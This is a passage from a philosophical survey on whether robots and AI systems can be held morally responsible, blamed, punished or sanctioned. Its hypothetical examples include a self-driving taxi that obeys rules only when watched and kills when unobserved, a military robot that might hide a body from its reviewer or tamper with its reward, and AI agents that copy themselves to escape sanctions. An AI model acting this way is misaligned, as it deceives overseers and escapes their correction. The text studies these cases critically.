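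People also know little about each other's motives. They rarely ask why someone did the right thing, and they may praise a helpful guest who only wants to impress the others. They do ask wrongdoers, who often make up their reasons afterwards. Gogoshin concludes that the standard people apply in practice is reliable behaviour in line with moral norms, so a robot that behaves this way meets it. Acting for moral reasons is a further achievement, which praise and blame cannot directly produce and which many adults, like robots, may lack. People need to be sensitive to approval to learn the rules, but a robot could get them from its designers.

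This doesn't follow, because people can use the behaviour they see to judge motives they can't see. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is judging the infection. If a family learns that an attentive nephew was after the inheritance, they take back their praise, although his past behaviour is unchanged. Gogoshin grants that theories of praise and blame make such distinctions and denies only that people apply them well enough in practice. That is a reason to think that people often misjudge motives, but not that they judge only behaviour.

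Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. By the same reasoning, the standard also oddly implies that a robot that ran people over whenever it was in a hurry would not be responsible at all, while one that usually behaved well would be responsible for a rare lapse.

A robot that feels no guilt cannot take blame to heart, and nobody can really forgive it. Gogoshin discusses this problem as a "blame vacuum". One reply is that someone can be responsible even when nobody could appropriately blame them. Another is that people whom addiction, mental disorder or hardship has left unable to make amends still belong to the moral community. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of such people and give those they wronged some recourse. The same institutions could do this for robots. They might help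 the victims, but they would help just as much if the robot were not responsible.

### Companies

People hold companies responsible although no company feels guilt. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds his case on a comparison between companies and AI systems. One example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the deaths seemed to warrant. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap.

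List also cites formal results showing that a group can reach a decision that none of its members shares. Suppose three managers agree that a ship may sail only if the doors are shut, the crew is rested and the weather is suitable, and they settle each question by majority vote. Each manager doubts a different condition, so all three would keep the ship in port. But every condition passes by two votes to one, and the ship sails. It would be strange to treat that decision as simply the managers' own.

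List sets three conditions for an entity to be responsible. It must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have access to the information it needs for this, and control which option it takes. A gap in responsibility isn't enough, since hurricanes also do damage that nobody answers for. Companies can meet the three conditions with the help of compliance departments and ethics committees. Outsiders can challenge a company with reasons and get reasons back, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable". Animals fail the first condition. List thought the AI systems of 2021 did not meet all three, but saw no reason in principle why a machine could not.

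List thinks an entity can be responsible without the potential for conscious experience, but that it needs at least that potential to matter morally for its own sake. If he is right, an army could have a responsible machine without putting a moral patient at risk. Sparrow's condition that a responsible machine must be able to suffer rules this out.

Developers might give a machine moral judgement by writing constraints into it. That makes the machine easier to check in advance, but they would have to turn morality into rules. They could instead train it on thousands of examples, such as traffic situations labelled with the right response. This may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. For high-stakes uses, List thinks regulators should require that either the system itself or a legal representative be fit to answer for what the system does.

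List requires a conversable agent to act on its judgements, so a language model that discusses objections to its conduct may look conversable without being so. For example, an insurance agent that agrees that lying is wrong and then lies to the next customer would not meet this requirement.

Another worry is that a company responds to reasons only because the people in it do. List answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds, and that a machine could do so through a different mechanism. The comparison with companies supports the claim that something can be responsible without feelings of its own. It gives less support to the claim that something can be responsible when no part of it understands a reason, because companies contain people who do.

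### Two taxi drivers

Daniel Tigard argues that a machine may be responsible in one sense but not another. Gogoshin explains that Tigard relies on Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility. An insurance agent with no regard for its customers would not be accountable, but it could still be answerable, provided that it made its own judgements and could explain them. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) use two examples to make a similar case for the third sense, attributability.

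Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that it usually pays to obey traffic rules, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

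Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same things about traffic rules. It monitors its passengers and its surroundings. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so.

Travis is ruthless, and it is fitting to disapprove of what he did. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same is true of Tesber:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if what explains the act is a desire for something bad or the lack of a desire for something good. The desire has to be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake.
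2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. It has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

They take the first premise from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, and admit that it is controversial.

Whether a taxi can want anything depends on what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories. On a simple functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring profit. On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a designer can give a state that function, as evolution can.

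The third theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, ties desire to learning from reward. When Louis dances with Ella and makes the right step, she smiles. Seeing her smile strengthens the connection in his brain between her movement and his step. Because smiles have this effect on him, Louis counts as wanting people to smile at him. Tesber would want profit in the same sense if signs of profit strengthened whatever had led to it. The fourth theory makes desire a disposition to have feelings such as pleasure. On this theory, they can say only that nobody yet knows which physical systems can feel.

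The reward theory fits Tesber better than it fits a language model whose training has ended. If desires are states of a system that learns from reward, a model with fixed parameters seems to have no desires, however persistently it pursues a task. The functionalist theories do not imply this, so the two kinds of theory may have different implications for whether such a model can be blameworthy.

The fourth step of the argument needs an account of how something missing can explain an event. Crops may fail because the rains did not arrive. They would also have survived if aliens had given every creature on Earth eternal life, but nobody would explain the failed harvest by the absence of aliens. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that a missing cause explains something only if it could easily have been present. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's missing desire to avoid killing people passes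 this test, because its programmers could easily have included that desire, and Tesber would then have stopped. They think their account does not make toddlers or dogs blameworthy, because neither could easily have had such a desire.

The test also distinguishes indifference from malfunction. If Tesber had mistaken the man for a shadow, a desire to avoid killing would have made no difference, and the taxi would not have been to blame. But under this test, a machine's blameworthiness depends partly on how easily its makers could have made it better, which is also a reason to blame the makers. Altehenger and colleagues allow for blaming both.

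Hakli and Mäkelä would object that engineers gave Tesber its aims. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though his history might make it unfair to sanction him. The same goes for JoJo, the dictator's son.

This reply works because Altehenger and colleagues defend only a mild kind of blame, which consists of a negative moral judgement of the machine and disapproval of what it did, without resentment or any licence to punish. They think such blame is also useful to the people who express it. Even someone who is sure that Tesber cannot suffer or deserve anything could agree that it is ruthless.

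### Discipline without suffering

In *Punishing Robots*, Zając accepts that a robot without feelings cannot suffer, but argues that armies can achieve most of what they want from punishment by other means. They can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by reprogramming it. They would lose only retribution, and Zając doubts that retribution is worth much by itself. States often give it up when they make peace, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity.

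Zając argues that a threat to a robot's goals can deter it, much as the fear of painful punishment deters people. If a commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed opponents without killing any unarmed people, a robot that understands the order will not try to kill anyone unarmed. If the order allows up to three such deaths, the robot still has a reason to avoid them, since each one reduces the number still allowed. Zając also imagines a robot that wants a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders include a warning that if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer will declare the mission a failure.

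Let *s* be the robot's chance of clearing the house if it spares everyone who is unarmed, and *k* its chance if it kills one of them. Killing improves its prospects only if

0.1 × *k* > *s*

Even if killing guaranteed that it would clear the house (*k* = 1), the robot would kill only if *s* was below 10%.

Such orders can leave gaps. Zając points out that a robot allowed three deaths might reach the last room without having caused any, and then throw in grenades even though three civilians are inside. Under the 90% rule, once one unarmed person has died, further deaths would bring the robot no further penalty, and it would have a reason to hide the body from the reviewer. Zając also mentions that a machine might tamper with its own reward, but does not expect this to be a serious danger at the level of AI under discussion.

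In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Zac Cogley, a philosopher who went on to work in the AI industry, argues that robots should respond to blame itself. Robots that work among people will sometimes make mistakes, he says, and they need to learn from criticism as people do. He calls the state that would make them do this "machine guilt". A robot would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and to evaluate its future options differently as a result, but it would not have to feel pain.

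Cogley thinks that such a robot could deserve blame. When we blame someone, we mark the act as wrong and call on the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault. The robot did act wrongly, and it could acknowledge this by telling people that it was changing its ways. Cogley concedes that punishment in the strict sense may require harm, so he writes "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. If people need to feel the pain of guilt to improve and a robot does not, he sees that as a good thing. If people simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks this should make us question how we punish people. But a retributivist can believe that a murderer deserves to suffer without enjoying the murderer's suffering. Cogley leaves this view out because he considers only education and enjoyment as reasons for making wrongdoers suffer.

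A natural objection is that all this is repair, not punishment. If a doctor secretly gave the thieving bookkeeper a drug that made her honest, nobody would say she had served a sentence. Reprogramming a robot is similar, because it works whether or not the robot registers that anyone condemned it. Zając can accept this, since the aim was to replace punishment with something that works at least as well.

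The objection matters more to Cogley, who wants robots to deserve what people do to them. His robot changes because it registers that people judge its act to be wrong, which is closer to reform than to repair. But he admits that engineers could build it to revise its behaviour as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. Disabling the robot would then teach it nothing more, and it couldn't reform if it were destroyed. The remaining purpose of punishing* it is to send a message to other people. Cogley thinks punishing* a robot for a war crime would show enemies that their lives count.

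### Sanctions as incentives

A court, unlike a commander who can write a penalty into a robot's orders, has to deal with agents whose goals it did not choose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law can still influence AI agents because these agents pursue goals and change their plans when they meet obstacles. A competent agent will refrain from misconduct if it learns that the resulting sanction would set back its goals overall. This argument does not require the agent to be conscious or to care about the law.

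Fining the owner is not always enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murders several people, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company may have had no way to foresee the killings, whereas the employee could have chosen not to commit them. Arbel and colleagues think that owners of AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position, because they use agents to avoid having to check every decision.

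A sanction also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either acts badly. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. AI agents make this problem worse because they can copy themselves, hand work to other models and disappear.

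Suppose the insurance agent spends money on its goals and gains 100 from a false promise. The regulator detects half of such lies and fines the agent 300 for each one it detects. The expected fine is 150, which is more than the agent gains by lying. If half of the fines instead fall on an unrelated agent, the expected fine drops to 75 and lying becomes profitable.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people would own and AI agents would run. It would hold money and computing power, and anything done in its name would need a digital certificate. A fine would limit what the agents running it could achieve, so they would have a reason to keep out agents with other goals. This would work best for agents with long-term goals, since a fine the following month comes too late to matter to an agent whose goals end with a single conversation. Experiments are needed to find out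 how strongly current models respond to incentives.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of what AI systems really are. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, often to solve practical problems. The community can split up the bundle, for example by making an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote.

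Maritime law provides a precedent. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for harm the ship caused, though nobody believes the ship is conscious. An AI agent that earned enough to cover its own server costs could keep running for years after its owner died. Leibo and colleagues suggest that if it then caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

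However, paying victims and deterring misconduct require different things. Selling a ship compensates the victims and puts pressure on shipowners, but it doesn't influence the ship, which makes no decisions. An AI agent without an owner could also pay compensation if it had money, but a court could deter it only if it would foresee the loss and act to avoid it, as Arbel and colleagues expect competent agents to do.

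*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also starts from the purpose of accountability, which it takes to be maintaining or improving society, but concludes that only humans should be held to account as moral agents. One reason for doubt is that an artificial agent may be unable to become more fearful or vigilant in response to a sanction. It may also not identify with a system that has been shut down, so punishing one machine might not deter others. These are good reasons not to assume that sanctions will work on a given system, but they would not apply to a system that sanctions did make more careful.

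### Following norms and caring about them

An agent that obeys the law only to avoid fines follows norms it does not care about. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises a related objection, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a practice in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments. People assess what a language model says as part of this practice, but on this view the model does not keep score of anyone's commitments, so it has no standing as a participant whom others could hold to a norm.

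Gogoshin can reply that many people follow norms for the wrong reasons and still count as responsible. Altehenger and colleagues answer instead that not caring is what makes Tesber blameworthy. They also think a healthcare robot could show good will if it had an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering. List agrees that responsible agents must be able to make judgements about right and wrong, and thinks a machine might one day do so.

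Tesber also shows why caring makes a practical difference. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually benefits it, especially when people can see it, so an observer might think it is an excellent driver. If Gogoshin's standard covers only observed behaviour, Tesber could meet it until the night in the lane, and even afterwards if nobody found out. If the standard also covers what Tesber would do unobserved, people need some idea of its goals, and good behaviour in front of witnesses is weak evidence of those.

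### Thermostats

If responding is enough, it might seem that people could blame a thermostat, which does what they expect of it and behaves differently when someone turns the dial. Arbel and colleagues mention that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. The small system that learned to choose between truth and deception has no idea what a lie is, but it also responds to rewards.

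Most of these philosophers and lawyers require more than this kind of response. A thermostat cannot learn about a fine and take it into account in advance, so legal incentives have no effect on it. Nor can it judge that an option is wrong, as List requires. Zając argues similarly that a simple robot weapon that cannot tell armed people from unarmed ones can no more be deterred than a grenade can. If a thermostat fails and a tenant freezes, Altehenger and colleagues' account does not require us to blame the thermostat, because it could not easily have had a desire to keep the tenant alive.

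Gogoshin has more difficulty here, because a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C reliably meets the expectations of its role. One reply is that these are not moral expectations, and that a responsible robot would have to apply moral norms by itself in the situations it faces. But it would then have to recognise which norms apply in a situation its designers never described, so the standard would no longer be only about behaviour.

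## The view that blaming a machine matters for the people who blame

Cogley would punish a robot for a war crime partly to show enemies that their lives count. This doesn't require any response from the robot, which may be destroyed before anyone hears of its punishment. Some philosophers think that much of our blame similarly matters to the person who blames, the victim and onlookers, however the one blamed responds. If so, people could have a reason to blame a machine that neither understands nor cares.

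Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend this view in detail. With Peter Schulte, they also wrote about Tesber, the ruthless taxi, to show that a machine can be blameworthy. Here they ask the separate question of whether blaming one makes sense. They consider only systems that have goals, represent how things are, and act on both. Their argument is short:

1. Blame has several valuable functions, by which they mean good effects.
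2. If it would still have enough of these effects when people directed it at a new kind of target, people have a reason to blame targets of that kind.
3. It would still have enough of them when people directed it at AI systems.
4. So people have a reason to blame AI systems.

They call this reason pro tanto, meaning that it counts in favour of blaming but other reasons may outweigh it. They use "blame" broadly, to include open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritises getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

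### Retribution and changing behaviour

Altehenger and Menges see no value in blame's retributive function, because they do not think it good in itself that a guilty party suffers harm. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system. To do so, it would have to cause the system pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. Present systems probably feel nothing, and it is unclear whether they have interests or a quality of life. They may have desires, but blame would frustrate few of them, whereas almost all people mind being blamed.

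Retribution needs a target that blame can harm and, if Sparrow is right about child soldiers, one that understands the moral side of what it did. Altehenger and Menges say only that retribution is unlikely to work on systems that exist now or will exist soon, which leaves room for exceptions. Zając's robot, which wants a reviewer to declare its mission a success, might be one.

Blame can also change what its target does next. A system might count the complaints against it and alert a human supervisor, who would review them and adjust its priorities. Or it might learn from many examples of blame and keep learning from new ones. Altehenger and Menges even see advantages in such systems over people, who may give in to temptation despite knowing better or respond to blame by blaming someone else.

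That seems too optimistic. A system that learns from complaints learns about the lapses people notice, so the car might become careful only where pedestrians can see it. Still, this function requires only that the system detect blame and change in response, not that it understand why it was wrong. If a supervisor makes the change, a complaints form would work as well as blaming the machine.

### Blaming the dead

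If a friend tells a mean joke about you and you blame her for it, you start a conversation. She can explain herself, learn how the joke came across and ask you to forgive her. She has to understand you to do any of this. Altehenger and Menges thought that the AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, could not take part in such a conversation, partly because not even their designers knew why they reached one decision rather than another. A chatbot will readily produce an explanation and an apology, but the explanation may not match what led to its answer. Engineers could add something like a flight recorder to show how a system decides, but the system might still not understand a complaint.

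Their main argument does not depend on machines improving. People still talk about the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer explain themselves, apologise or reform. These conversations help the living recognise moral reasons and avoid committing similar wrongs. Pedestrians can likewise discuss the car's behaviour with one another, even if they cannot talk to it.

The comparison shows that a target need not understand blame when people express it, but not that the target need never have understood anything. The slaveholders were fitting targets of blame when they acted, and remained so after they died. A flood may be a closer comparison, since a town can talk about one for years, and learn from it, without blaming the river. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a river has no priorities, whereas the car ranks speed above people's safety. But their case would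 then depend on the car's goals, and the comparison with the dead would add little.

They also use the example of blaming the dead to explain blame as protest. Angela Smith holds that people who blame are asserting that the victim did not deserve such treatment, and are seeking acknowledgement of this from the wrongdoer or others in the moral community. *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest* (Talbert, 2012) describes such protest as "meant largely for the protester and for his fellow sufferers". People can protest against a cruel dictator who will never hear of it. Pedestrians who protest against the car's priorities show themselves and others that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands.

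A target of protest needn't understand the protest, but it seems to need attitudes or priorities that its conduct can express. If the car hits someone because a camera failed, its conduct expresses no disregard for pedestrians, so there is nothing in the car to protest against, though people may still have good reason to protest to the company that maintained the camera.

### What blame tells other people

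Shoemaker and Vargas (2019), in *Moral torch fishing*, think that all blame has the same function, which is to signal that the blamer is committed to certain norms. Suppose someone at work makes a racist joke about a colleague, and you angrily tell him that it was out of line. He, the bystanders and the colleague all learn where you stand, and she also learns that you are on her side. The signal may not reach the wrongdoer, as when people gossip about someone who isn't there.

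A woman who condemns the self-driving car shows that she cares about pedestrians, which lets others guess how she drives. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, where a diner who objects shows solidarity with the customers who have to wait. The machine does not have to understand such signals, and Altehenger and Menges expect them to become more important as machines take over work that people also do.

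But onlookers can learn something from the signal only if people who lack the commitment are less likely to send it. Altehenger and Menges think that blame is hard to fake because it is largely automatic. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* is more doubtful. It argues that praise and blame are often what economists call cheap talk, messages that senders lose nothing by sending, and that they become more credible where people disagree about morality and lose something by expressing them.

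Blaming a machine is usually cheap. Suppose that 60% of the people in an office care about fairness, and that all of them would speak up against an unfair colleague. Doing so risks a quarrel, so only 20% of the others would. The chance that someone who speaks up cares about fairness is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

If the target is a robot that cannot take offence, perhaps 90% of the others would join in. The chance is now

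0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%

That is barely more than the 60% anyone could have assumed beforehand. A diner who leaves without eating gives better evidence than one who only complains. *Signaling When Nobody Is Watching*, which concerns people who punish selfishness, also predicts that punishing reveals little about the punisher's trustworthiness when observers have better evidence. By the same reasoning, neighbours who have seen the woman drive would learn little more about her trustworthiness from what she says about the car.

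In *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, Piovarchy argues that hypocrites signal a commitment they don't sufficiently have, which threatens a system of signals on which everyone relies. This would explain why it is wrong for a man who speeds past schools to rage at the self-driving car. He misleads the people who hear him, even though he does the car no injustice.

### Trust and reliance

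The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges illustrate this with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who thinks a great butler must take the utmost care over the staff plan. If he became careless, his employer might give the job to someone else. Suppose an AI system replaces Stevens. Its users train it to put the staff plan first, and for a long time it does. Then it starts to prioritise searching the internet for bargains, and its staff plans become faulty, which leads to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one.

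Altehenger and Menges argue that the other party to such a relationship need not be human. After a ferry accident, the authorities may revoke the company's licence. When a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a stadium before a Euro 2020 match and injured two spectators, donors had reason to give the organisation less for a while. Companies and charities consist of people, but an owner may also want to spend less time with a pet that bites. On Scanlon's account, a party to a relationship must be able to make decisions and to meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident, but it doesn't have to understand why anyone is disappointed in it.

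This function is the easiest for a machine to serve, but it is also the least like blame, since people also replace unreliable boilers. Scanlon's own example of friendship involves more than withdrawing reliance. As the philosopher Eugene Chislenko recounts, Scanlon imagines that his friend Joe makes cruel jokes about him at a party. He might stop confiding in Joe, but he might also complain and demand an explanation, a justification or an apology. The users can stop relying on their software, but they could sincerely demand an apology only from something that could understand what it was apologising for.

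### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks people should stop looking at a machine's inner states to decide whether it is responsible. The usual conditions for responsibility, such as free choice and consciousness, concern mental states that nobody can verify even in other people. Yet people hold one another responsible every day by how others look and act. A court, for example, cannot inspect a defendant's will at the time of the crime, so it reconstructs the scene and tries to imagine what he was thinking.

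Coeckelbergh proposes treating machines in the same way. People may ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to act freely and to know what it is doing. They may then respond with virtual blame or punishment, which requires only that the robot appear to suffer. Designers could build a robot that looked unhappy when people blamed it. He compares this to the theatre, where the audience does not ask whether the actor really has the character's feelings.

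He did not think that the robots of 2009 looked like moral agents. He wrote that until one did, people should blame users and designers, who do look responsible. He also did not recommend virtual punishment. It could satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thought it would probably make society less humane. A chatbot that gives reasons and apologises looks more like the moral agent he had in mind than those robots did.

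Courts do rely on appearances, but as evidence of what a defendant was really like. If a defendant seemed calm and deliberate, and it later turns out that someone had drugged him, the court has reason to change its verdict. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are better than others, and it is hard to see what could make them better except being closer to the truth. His proposal would also give manufacturers a lot of influence. If two cars ran the same software and had the same record, and the company fitted one with a remorseful voice, people would have more reason to hold that car responsible.

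### The retribution gap

Simulated remorse might appeal to people who want revenge. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this want will often have no fitting target:

1. When someone suffers harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more of what people now do, they will cause more of the harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people behind them.
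4. In many cases neither will deserve it.
5. So there will be a gap between the punishment that people want and the punishment that anyone deserves.

To support the first step, Danaher notes that all human societies punish and that people in experiments punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even if they say they favour deterrence. The fourth step has two parts. The first is that robots probably lack the mental capacities that make someone culpable. The second is that their designers neither intend nor foresee much of what a learning machine does, and any remaining blame is shared by a large team, so each member bears little of it.

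Compensating victims is an easier problem. The law can require a company to pay them whether or not it was at fault, or an insurance fund can pay. But a victim's family may receive the money and still feel that someone should be in prison.

People may take out their anger on robots, as the hotel owner Basil Fawlty does on his broken-down car when he thrashes it with a branch in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher replies that people who satisfied their wish for retribution this way would be tricking themselves. Worse, manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers themselves deserve.

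Another suggestion is that senior managers should answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but warns that it could be unjust. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for atrocities by his troops, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the atrocities. Fear of such liability might also delay robots that save lives, such as safer cars.

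As Danaher grants, a strict retributivist need not be troubled by the retribution gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people will find scapegoats or lose respect for the law, but he also sees an opportunity for those who oppose retribution. Cogley, in his essay for The Gradient, thinks it might be good if other theories of punishment were considered. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) uses a debunking argument against the retributive intuitions themselves, explaining where they come from in a way that gives people less reason to trust them.

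Blaming the car as a protest or a signal would not close Danaher's gap, because it would not punish anyone who deserves it. But if a bereaved family mainly wants others to acknowledge that the death should not have happened, publicly condemning the car could help them, even if nobody goes to prison.

### Praise, thanks and credit

Altehenger and Menges set praise aside, as much of the literature does. Several of the functions they attribute to blame seem to carry over to praise. A passenger who praises the car for stopping for a child tells others what she values, and may start a conversation about good driving. If the system learns from her praise, it may also become more likely to stop next time. Protest has no obvious counterpart in praise, because nobody has suffered a wrong. Praise is probably also a weaker signal than blame, since it seldom starts a quarrel even when directed at a person.

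The philosopher Dana Nelkin argues that a psychopath cannot be cruel and that a "pro-social psychopath" could not be kind. Talbert (2021) replies that, even if she is right, what these people do can matter to others in a way that makes blame and praise appropriate. This argument may not extend to machines, because a psychopath still has attitudes towards other people and a machine may have none.

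Gratitude is harder to justify, because on Strawson's account it responds to the will behind an act. Ho develops Strawson's idea with an example in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*. Jane falls on the stairs, and a stranger sees that she needs help but walks away. She has reason to resent him, because people expect goodwill even from strangers. Ho argues that robots without consciousness, emotions or a sense of self do not share in the reasons this expectation creates. If so, Jane would have reason to be glad that a robot helped her up, but not to be grateful to it.

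She might still say "thank you", because she wants to stay in the habit or because her children are listening. These are the kind of reasons Altehenger and Menges have in mind, since they concern the speaker and her audience. But they don't give her a reason to feel grateful.

Thanking a machine usually harms nobody, but giving it credit can harm the person who did the work. Suppose a hospital announces that its AI system found a tumour early, when a radiographer had noticed a faint shadow and insisted on a second scan. She may lose a promotion as a result, while the machine gains nothing. The company that sells the system has a reason to encourage such mistakes, since praise for the machine helps sales. It also has a reason to encourage people to blame the machine when something goes wrong, if that keeps them from blaming the company.

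### Only theatre?

A pedestrian who shouts at a car that cannot understand him may seem no more sensible than Basil Fawlty beating his car with a branch. Altehenger and Menges concede that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and in this paper they leave open whether an AI system can be. But they argue that blaming someone who is not blameworthy is normally wrong because it is unfair, and unfair because blame hurts. If blame does not hurt a machine, this reason not to blame it does not apply.

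That deals with fairness, but blame can be fair and still be a mistake. Someone who is terrified of a harmless moth is not being unfair to it, but the moth does not warrant his fear. Strawson made a similar point about people: the good effects of blame are the wrong sort of basis for it. Altehenger and Menges can reply that they are defending a practice and never said the car deserved resentment. However, some of the benefits they list depend on sincerity. If anger is informative because it is automatic, then people who make themselves angry at a car for the sake of those benefits make anger less informative. This is less of a problem for protest, because a pedestrian can calmly and sincerely say that the car's priorities are unacceptable without believing that the car deserves anything.

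Babushkina makes a stronger objection in *Robots to Blame?* (2020). She argues that blaming robots does not meet the rational constraints on blame or on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and that it is morally wrong in itself. She wants to preserve justifiable moral practices as social robots take over roles that only people used to have.

Altehenger and Menges could accept much of the first claim, since they allow that blaming a machine might be "misfired" blame. The second is harder to reconcile with their view. If blaming a robot is always wrong, people's reason for doing it would always be outweighed. But if blame does the robot no harm, something else must make it wrong. Side effects, such as letting a company escape criticism, can't be the only explanation, because then the blame would not be wrong in itself. Perhaps it is disrespectful to victims, who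 deserve an answer from someone able to give one. That would be a good reason not to blame only the robot, but it is less clear that it rules out blaming the robot as well.

### Blaming the makers instead

Pedestrians could also blame the company that put the car on the road. They would still be protesting, showing what they value and talking about right and wrong. The company could understand the complaint and change the software in every car.

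Altehenger and Menges agree that blaming a machine may distract people from a designer or company that is at fault. They say that in such cases people should sometimes blame only the humans. In other cases, no human is to blame, or someone is but can't be reached when a response is urgent, for instance because a victim needs to know at once that others are on their side.

The robot waiter is a good test of this last reply. A diner could tell the customers the robot has kept waiting that this is disgraceful, and ask for the manager. She would be condemning what happened and taking their side without blaming the robot. So the victims' need for support is a reason to condemn the robot's conduct straight away, but not yet a reason to blame the robot. Where no human is at fault, people can still say that a death was unacceptable and demand changes.

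The case for blaming the machine itself seems strongest when the machine has learned priorities that nobody chose, because people then cannot say what went wrong without criticising its goals. Whether this criticism counts as blame depends on what blame involves. If blame is only the mild disapproval that the argument about Tesber supports, the pedestrians are already blaming the car. If it includes resentment, they would also need a reason to resent the car, and the benefits of protest are not such a reason.

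Blame can also harm people who had nothing to do with the machine. *Who Is Responsible?* (2025), a paper on social identity and robot errors, points out that robots often fill roles that people associate with particular social groups. When a robot fails, people may expect members of the group associated with its role to make up for the error, and may blame them if they don't. For example, if a care robot fails to bring a patient's lunch, the patient's family may be angrier with the nurse who didn't step in than with the robot or its manufacturer.

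Altehenger and Menges can accept that such drawbacks count against blaming machines, because they claim only to offer one reason for it. They do not say that anyone has to blame a machine, or that blaming one is just like blaming a person. Someone who agreed with their whole argument could still decide, after most accidents, to complain to the company and not blame the car.

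## The view that a community's judgement decides whether a machine acted well

People who see no point in blaming a self-driving car can still disapprove of how it drove. If enough of them disapprove, perhaps that settles whether it drove badly. Supporters of this idea rely on community evaluation, which is the approval or disapproval of a machine's conduct by members of a group, taken singly or combined. The machine doesn't have to suffer, understand the verdict or deserve it, because the members are judging what it did.

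On this view, a machine acted rightly in a situation if the relevant community approves of what it did. Someone has to decide who belongs to that community, how much its members should know before they answer, how to combine their answers when they disagree, and what role their approval is supposed to play.

### Evidence, procedure or criterion

Suppose an elderly woman falls, seems unhurt, and asks her care robot not to tell her daughter. The robot keeps quiet, and most people in her town approve when they hear about it. Their approval could matter in three ways:

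- As evidence: the townspeople know a good deal about falls, families and privacy, so their approval gives the daughter some reason to think that the robot acted rightly.
- As a procedure: the town may have agreed beforehand that residents would vote on what care robots may keep private. The robot then did what the town allowed, whether or not the residents voted wisely.
- As a criterion: the approval is what makes the robot's silence right, so there is nothing further for the residents to get wrong.

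How strongly approval indicates right conduct depends on how often people also approve of wrong conduct. If a community approves of 80% of robots' right actions and 30% of their wrong ones, its approval raises the probability that a robot acted rightly from an assumed 50% to about 73%. If it approves of 80% of both, its approval provides no evidence either way. This calculation makes sense only if something other than approval makes conduct right, which supporters of the criterion version deny.

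### Spectators, real and ideal

The Scottish philosopher David Hume came close to the criterion version in his account of human virtue. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asked readers to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that makes it vicious. He thought they would find passions, motives and events, but no vice until they turned to their own feeling of disapproval. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he defined virtue as any quality of mind that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation".

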